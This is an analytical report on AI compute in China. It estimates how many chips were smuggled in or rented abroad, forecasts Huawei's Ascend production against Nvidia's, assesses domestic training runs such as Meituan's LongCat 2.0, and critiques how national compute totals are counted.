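The largest case involves Supermicro. The US Department of Justice indicted several of the company's employees, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the front company had no capacity to use so many servers and that most of them went to China through brokers. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of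 the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. The documents and named defendants make this case stronger evidence than press reports, but prosecutors have not yet proved it in court.

The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia inspected the company's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, as about 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) that may have gone to China. Nobody has shown publicly where the chips are, so Epoch's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

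On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to them and should expect a refusal. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. It did not state in the rule that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (ChinaTechNews.com, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026), and investigations in the US and Singapore continue (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

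The timing also makes the listing hard to treat as new evidence, because BIS may have acted in November on what it already knew. The listing followed press reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it had delayed the listing for months.

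The remaining cases are much smaller. In one, investigators allege that a company called Aperia diverted about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million. In another, a broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s.

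### From known cases to a total

To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI has to guess what share has been detected. Its median guess is about 25%, with a 90% interval given as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The guess draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25% and 33%, respectively. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. This reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

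In its simplest form the calculation is the known amount divided by the detection rate:

282,000 H100e ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.1 million H100e

This is higher than Epoch AI's result because the model first discounts the cases, assuming that reports are about 80% accurate and allowing for chips that left the legal supply chain but never reached China. The model's median for this method is 530,000 H100e, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 remain after the discounts.

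| Assumed detection rate | Total if all 282,000 H100e reached China | Total if about 130,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 520,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 160,000 |

The estimate varies eightfold depending on the assumed detection rate, and no available evidence narrows that range much. The totals in the second column are close to the model's own 90% interval for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

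The estimate also depends heavily on which cases have surfaced. Before the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases emerged, the list would have contained about 30,000 H100e, and dividing by 25% would have given only 120,000, about a tenth of the undiscounted total. The model addresses this problem with a wide interval.

### Counting the sellers instead

Epoch AI's second method starts with dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise for customers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100. One dealer told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000, almost as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

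The method multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. The average is higher because a few very large dealers can sell more than all the rest combined. For the months in 2025 when the US barred the H20, Epoch AI allows for even larger dealers, since the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in that period and that one seller handled almost $400 million.

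Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade and scales up its estimate of dealer sales to cover the rest. The resulting median is 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two methods roughly agree. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the case-based method, and gets a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is higher than the simple average of the two medians, 615,000, even though the case-based method has the lower median and gets more weight. As Epoch AI acknowledges, this is because both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods tend to have different errors. But they share some evidence.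 Five of the cases appear in both lists, and Supermicro servers feature prominently in the *Financial Times* report, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty somewhat.

### How the smuggling estimates compare

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS made the first of the main public estimates, which covered 2024. ChinaTalk used their 2024 figure and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table gives medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets where available.

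| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China in 2024 is higher than the CNAS estimate it is based on. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled and assumed that a third of them were A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s. ChinaTalk assumed that smugglers would take only the best chips, so it counted each chip as one H100.

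Most of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates also comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI counts only 23% more chips than ChinaTalk (466,000 against 378,000), but its total in H100e is 47% higher because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The *Financial Times* report and both big cases support that assumption.

The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are of the same order of magnitude, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and sales in 2024 from CNAS as well. Smugglers probably brought hundreds of thousands of H100e into China by the end of 2025, but it is much less clear whether they brought in more than the legal trade did.

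Smuggled chips may also be less useful than their specifications suggest. Nvidia will not service them, and ChinaTalk notes that outsiders do not know how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair a large cluster. Chips that arrive a few hundred at a time are hard to combine for one training run, though the Supermicro servers allegedly moved in much larger quantities.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia does not import them, so its use does not appear in customs records or seized shipments. Epoch AI says the rules in force in April 2026 generally allowed such rentals, unless the customer was on a sanctions list or the use was prohibited.

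ChinaTalk estimated the total with a simulation. It assigned ranges to overseas clusters built by or for Chinese companies, the largest of which is a ByteDance project with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. It then added projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and rented capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports. It also applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

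ChinaTalk calls this figure "the mother of all uncertainties". Its analyst asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. Even less is known about the smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. The multiplier for undiscovered rentals is therefore close to a pure guess.

If remote access is less certain than smuggling, its published range should be wider. But its upper end is only three times its lower end, whereas ChinaTalk's range for smuggling spans a factor of seven. A customer may also rent chips for only part of the year, and the same chips can serve American companies the rest of the time. A million H100e is therefore better read as capacity that Chinese companies might be able to use than as a stock they hold.

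Analysts disagree about whether that capacity can train frontier models. ChinaTalk's article says that Chinese companies probably can't use it for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. A commenter objected that latency isn't a barrier to training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad matter more.

Latency probably doesn't prevent a Chinese developer from training a model in a data centre abroad. The constant, time-critical traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data centre, while the developer only needs to send in data and code and collect the finished model. Latency would matter if a company tried to join chips in Malaysia and China into one cluster, but it has no need to do that. It does need to reserve enough tightly linked chips in one place for months. A project like the one in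 Johor could offer that, unlike thousands of chips scattered across small providers.

### The November 2026 rule

The US government also believes that rented chips can train advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

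The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

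12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

A cluster of 760 H100s would be just over a third the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3. At 33% of peak speed, it would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A developer that stayed just under the limit could therefore train a model on the scale of V3 in about five months, but would need almost three years for one on the estimated scale of Kimi K3. Spreading the work over several data centres networked to operate as one would not avoid the limit, because the rule counts linked sites together.

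The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made by foreign foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. It also formally abolishes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that was never enforced.

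It is hard to predict how much remote access will shrink. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, and BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which select videos or products for users. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, which can use such systems in TikTok. The same chips can usually train language models too, so the exemption will work as intended only if BIS can find out what customers run on them.

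## How many AI chips can China make, and can it train large models on them?

Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia produces that year. Memory limits Huawei's production more than processors do. Chinese developers can train large models on Huawei's chips, but they need many more of them than they would of Nvidia's. Meituan appears to have used Chinese chips to train a model with about 10²⁵ FLOP.

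### What limits output

Huawei designs its Ascend chips and relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make the dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating). Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030.

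Huawei could make up for low density with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur evenly across the silicon, the share of working dies (the yield) falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate:

yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137 mm²)

This gives 35% for a 400 mm² die and 18% for a 665 mm² die. Huawei's new Ascend 950 has two dies of roughly the smaller size, and its predecessor, the 910C, has two of roughly the larger. The 70% is only illustrative, but at that rate a wafer would supply more than three times as many working dies of the smaller size. This probably explains why the 950 is slower on paper than the 910C. CFR saw the drop in speed as a possible sign that SMIC had made few or none of the earlier chips. Huawei certainly had another source, since it obtained more than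 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025).

Patel and his co-authors concluded that SMIC would soon need only a fraction of its advanced capacity to make enough Ascend dies, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become the bottleneck. In December 2024, after the US announced controls on HBM but before companies had to comply, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, bringing China's stockpile to about 13 million. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was only beginning to produce HBM.

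### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates production from how many chips each source of memory can support. In the last column, an Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51 H100e and a 910C as 0.77.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
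| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's published total for Huawei's 2026 production is 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips that year, equal to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output would be 3.8% of Nvidia's. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power on average. Huawei's output would be at most 6% of Nvidia's, using the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favorable to Huawei.

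The total rests on uncertain inputs. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report on Huawei's plans. Epoch AI derives the smuggling figures from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, which it converts into gigabytes at an assumed price. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this is a weak check because half of the total already depends on Huawei's reported plans.

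Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year, and that a memory wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, the estimate of Huawei's total would rise to about 1.2 million H100e, still only 5% of Nvidia's.

About 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory, and only about 14% comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Most of the rest comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic per byte fetched from memory, so slow memory hurts performance less than it does when the model writes its answer.

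Other Chinese designers add a modest amount. Cunningham cites an estimate that Cambricon, the largest of them, shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025. If Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, China will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Different makers' chips use different software and number formats, so developers can't easily combine them in one training cluster.

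### Forecasts to 2030

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI bases its main forecast on Chinese memory alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. On that estimate, Huawei could make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

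Epoch AI divides the gap between the two companies into Nvidia's advantage in usable memory and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total computing power between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

The memory shortage eases considerably as CXMT expands. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will account for nearly as much of the gap as the memory shortage does. The 9.1 figure is quite uncertain because Nvidia has not decided how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, and doubling that would roughly halve both the 9.1 figure and the total gap.

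Smuggled memory would help Huawei but would not close its gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's rougher scenario for 2030, China's HBM capacity grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

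Huawei mainly plans to compensate for low transistor density by stacking processor dies on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. It plans to do this in phone chips first and in an Ascend AI chip only in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

### Why the forecasts differ

Huawei's published roadmap looks more optimistic than Epoch AI's forecast, but it mainly concerns the speed of each chip. In September 2025 the company promised to double computing power with each generation through 2028 and announced a cluster of more than 500,000 chips (zhangxinyue, 2025). A year later it presented a faster schedule, with a sevenfold gain over two generations. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's study, Somala and Bye (2026) attribute part of the gain to a design that favours less precise arithmetic. They still expect Huawei to remain about four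 years behind Nvidia until 2030. One 500,000-chip cluster would take a third of Huawei's estimated production in 2026.

Forecasts of the number of chips differ much more.

| Forecast for 2026 | Ascend chips | Treatment of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, main case | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| CFR, median case | 1 million | Not modelled separately |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Chinese, stockpiled and smuggled HBM, plus slower memory |
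| CFR, aggressive case | 2 million | Not modelled separately |
| Patel and colleagues, no memory limit | Over 5 million | Enough HBM for every die |

The estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how much memory Huawei can get, and what kind. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI nearly agree about Chinese-made HBM, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for 240,000 chips. The other 1.26 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate use stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to be gone by then and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei evidently decided that slower memory was good enough for part of the work. Even if Huawei had unlimited HBM and made 5 million 910Cs, they would amount to about 3.9 million H100e, a sixth of Nvidia's output in 2026.

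In December 2025, CFR used a median estimate of 400,000 Ascend chips for that year, which now looks too low. It described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and his co-authors had estimated 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. CFR also cited SemiAnalysis as expecting only 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025, which appears to be a misreading of SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. CFR's conclusion still holds because its aggressive case covers the higher numbers and leaves Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

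### Meituan's LongCat 2.0

Chinese developers have long preferred to train on foreign chips. Epoch AI found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Developers complained that CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, was unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

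Meituan's LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, is the strongest public evidence that domestic chips can handle a large training run. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active on average, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. Meituan reports that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days" and that its engineers never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. The company used 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The run took more than a month, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes.

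The token formula gives the training compute:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan did not publish the exact duration or the utilisation, so Cunningham estimated them. He assumed that the chips were Ascend 910Bs and achieved 30% of their peak speed while working, a figure Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. With a peak of 3.76 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the work would take:

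1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.76 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.0 million accelerator-days

Cunningham then allowed for failures, restarts and communication delays, assuming that the cluster made progress between 40% and 75% of the time. His central estimate is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips, with a range of about 28 to 52 days. Meituan's word "millions" suggests a slower run, since it implies at least 2 million accelerator-days, or 40 days on 50,000 chips. In that case the cluster averaged no more than about 16% of its peak speed over the whole run.

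Analysts have also had to infer which chips Meituan used. Meituan said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concluded that this ruled out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and pointed to the 910B, which has 64. Tabbit notes that some users guessed the 910C because Meituan credited a Huawei communication library. That credit suggests Huawei made the chips, but it doesn't indicate which model they were.

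The cluster's layout is some evidence that Meituan used 910Cs. Meituan linked up to 48 machines of eight chips each in a tightly connected group, for a total of 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which uses 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so Meituan may have counted each die, with its 64 gigabytes of memory, as a separate accelerator. This would hardly change the estimated duration, because one 910C die is about as fast as a 910B.

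Getting the run to work took a lot of engineering. According to BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4*, Meituan wanted calculations to give identical results every time, which makes faults easier to find. But the first versions of such operations ran 20 to 70 times slower on the domestic chips. The team rewrote one of the main operations and cut its performance loss to about 5%.

No outsider has verified which chips Meituan used, and nobody can tell from the published weights. But the account is credible because the reported chips, tokens and duration are consistent with each other. It is evidence for a training run less than half the estimated size of Kimi K3's. Cunningham reports that outside tests place LongCat near Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

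### Why the exchange rate depends on the work

In a leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng compared 16,000 Huawei accelerators with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells, which implies a ratio of four Huawei chips to one Blackwell. Bloomberg reported that the leak frustrated Liang and that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round, which suggests the transcript is genuine. Cunningham tested the ratio by comparing Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip.

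| Measure | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | About 5 |
| Delivered inference | 2.9–3.3 |
| Delivered training | 8–10 |

Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model writes an answer, and Nvidia's lead there is only about two to one. Reading prompts depends more on arithmetic, where the lead is about five to one. A mixture of the two falls in between, so four to one is a reasonable, slightly cautious ratio for planning inference.

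Training depends mainly on arithmetic, and there it takes five Ascends to match one Nvidia chip. But the chips also have to exchange updates constantly, and one slow or broken machine can delay thousands of others. Cunningham estimates that these delays raise the ratio to between eight and ten to one. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends would then match 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips for training.

These ratios come from Cunningham's model rather than from side-by-side tests, and software can change them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek's V4 Pro further on 910Cs, updating all of its parameters. With openly available settings, the chips achieved 11.7% of their peak speed. Communication took up 52% of the measured running time, and the code for V4's unusual attention mechanism left the arithmetic units mostly idle. The team raised the chips'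 speed to 34.2% of peak by dividing the work differently among them and rewriting the slowest code.

That is at the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training on Nvidia's H800s. Ascends can therefore reach about the same share of their peak speed as Nvidia chips when engineers tune the software for a particular model. But their peak speed is still much lower, and this measure of utilisation excludes time lost to breakdowns, which matters more in a long run on tens of thousands of chips.

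### Was DeepSeek V4 trained on Huawei chips?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascends. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on Ascends. As Cunningham points out, "training" could mean pre-training or post-training, which place very different demands on the chips. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model spends most of its time generating answers for other programs to score. This is largely inference, which suits Ascends, and separate groups of chips can do it without constantly communicating.

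The public evidence supports some post-training on Ascends but does not show that V4 was pre-trained on them. Pre-training on the 950 series is unlikely because Huawei began mass-producing the 950PR only in early 2026, and the 950DT came later that year. To pre-train V4 on Ascends, DeepSeek would have had to use older chips for most of the work, and the 910C does not natively support the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains.

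On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the inference code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's 950DT, and said the system already served large numbers of users. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at 137.9 tokens per second. The headline presents the second figure as one chip's output, but the article gives it as the speed of a single stream, and a chip can serve many streams at once.

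Reusing earlier processing also accounts for much of the short wait. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed 97.2% of those tokens in earlier requests, leaving only about 2,800 new ones per prompt. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) likewise describes the release as inference code. DeepSeek's figures are good evidence that the 950DT works for a demanding commercial service. They don't establish how its performance compares with that of Nvidia chips, which would require running the same test on both.

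In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They consider the software already mature, whereas Epoch AI judges it to be years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel argue that each company supplies what the other lacks. DeepSeek has demanding models and engineers who can improve Huawei's software, and Huawei has chips that DeepSeek can buy. Their cooperation could make Huawei's Ascend chips more useful for training, but it won't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

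### What a larger run would take

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model on the scale of Kimi K3 in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). The same number of GB300s could do it in about five days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is roughly four times as large, so at his central estimate it would take 100,000 950DTs more than three months. Those chips would be nearly a third of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The developer would also need chips for experiments, and it would have to compete for Ascends with fast memory, which chatbots and coding assistants also need.

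## How much AI compute does China have in total?

Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI compute in early 2026, according to two estimates from ChinaTalk. That is roughly a seventh of the world's total. About 1.8 million H100e was inside China, and the rest was in rented data centres abroad. The Chinese government's figure for the end of 2025 converts to about 1.6 million H100e. These numbers are all rough, and a national total doesn't show how much compute any one developer could put into a training run.

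### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk published its two estimates on consecutive days in April 2026. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the first, added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, made themselves or rented abroad.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
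| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei's chips account for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold 470,000 chips, but they are much weaker and add only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon adds 44,000, and seven smaller designers together add about 89,000. Zakaria trusts these estimates more than those for smuggling and rentals because he could draw on company reports. He is less sure that the chips deliver their rated speeds.

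The 90% interval for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, comes from adding the lower ends of the four estimates, then the upper ends. This method is correct only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction at once. If their errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider interval may still be better, because the range for rentals is probably too narrow.

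Later evidence mostly points to a higher total. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 663,000 H100e would raise it to about 3.05 million. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 1.5 gigawatts would run more than a million H100s, at least twice ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling. The estimates may differ partly because ChinaTalk counted smuggled chips only up to the end of 2025. However, Zakaria did not subtract chips that have worn out, which would lower the total.

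Epoch AI put the world's stock at 20 million H100e at the time. By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese companies could use 14% of that stock, but only 9% of the world's stock was in China. Which share to use depends on the question, because the larger one includes chips rented abroad, which help Chinese companies today but which the US can cut off.

### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino, who wrote ChinaTalk's second article, estimated how much compute China's AI services need and used that to estimate the number of chips. He and Zakaria didn't compare totals until both had finished.

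Corvino estimated that inference in China uses 237,000 H100e around the clock. The largest category, at 50,000, is businesses that call AI models from their own software. To get this number, he started with OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, those customers would need 41,000 H100e. He then added guesses for other American companies and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the American total. He put recommendation algorithms at 30,000 H100e, and surveillance, military and industrial systems at 45,000, the figure he trusts least.

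The conversion from tokens to chips is uncertain. Corvino calculated that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, about sixteen times the rate he used for business customers. Casual users may get smaller models, which would explain some of the difference. If either rate is off by a factor of a few, the demand estimate for that group would be off by a similar factor.

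For training, he started from DeepSeek-V3's reported 2.788 million chip-hours and raised it by half, because he suspects that Chinese developers understate their compute. He then allowed for several runs a year, plus failed experiments, at five large companies, ten mid-sized developers and five state or military bodies. With video, image and self-driving models, the total came to 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 107 times V3's reported figure. He assumed that training clusters run four months a year at 80% utilisation, which gives 2,336 hours per chip a year.

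Inference: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

Training: 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

Whole fleet: 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 0.55 is the share of installed inference chips that are busy at a given moment. The first two lines add up to 558,000 after rounding, which is Corvino's floor, the fewest chips that could do the work he counted. The 0.20 is his estimate of utilisation across the whole fleet, the share of all chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. It is meant to account for chips in transit, waiting for installation, in reserve or idle between training runs. Corvino based it on conversations with other analysts and gave a plausible range of 10% to 30%.

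Corvino's calculation seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 figure it divides already includes idle chips. If 20% is the share of all chips that are busy, the calculation should divide only the compute in use. That is 271,000 H100e, made up of 237,000 for inference and an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year).

| Assumed share of the fleet in use | Fleet as Corvino calculated it | Fleet if idle time counts once |
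|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The 20% is unlikely to be the share of purchased chips that are installed and ready for work, although that reading could justify the published figure. Four-fifths of China's chips would then be in boxes, in transit or on standby, even though Chinese AI companies complain of shortages.

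Corvino also projected demand to the end of 2026. If inference doubled, the implied fleet would be about 5 million H100e. Fivefold growth would imply 11 million and tenfold growth 22 million, which he considers unlikely. These projections keep utilisation at 20%, though companies short of chips would presumably use the ones they have more heavily before adding more.

### Do the two estimates confirm each other?

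They provide very little confirmation. Corvino could have matched any count from 1.9 to 5.6 million by varying utilisation within his own range. He got 2.8 million because he chose 20%, and nobody has measured the utilisation rate in China.

Zakaria's total also includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, whereas Corvino's utilisation rate applies only to chips China has bought. Zakaria's comparable count, without the rented chips, is 1.8 million. To get that from a floor of 558,000, Corvino would have needed a utilisation rate of 31%, just outside his range.

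The numbers weren't shared in advance, which rules out copying but doesn't make the 20% figure any more certain. Corvino's work is more useful as a lower bound. If his workload estimates are about right, China needs at least half a million H100e to support its observable AI activity.

### What China's official figures measure

The Chinese government publishes a total for what it calls intelligent computing power, the combined speed of the country's AI chips. At the end of 2025 it was 1.59 million petaFLOPS, or 1,590 exaFLOPS, according to a National Data Administration figure reported by the state news agency Xinhua (Gao 2026, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*). An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, so this is a speed, unlike the FLOP totals for training runs, which count operations.

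The size of the number depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because AI chips run faster with less precise numbers. The National Data Administration specifies 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

At 8-bit precision, the same number would correspond to only 0.8 million. It is less clear whether officials always use a chip's ordinary speed. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for calculations that can skip half of the numbers, and using that higher figure would inflate the total.

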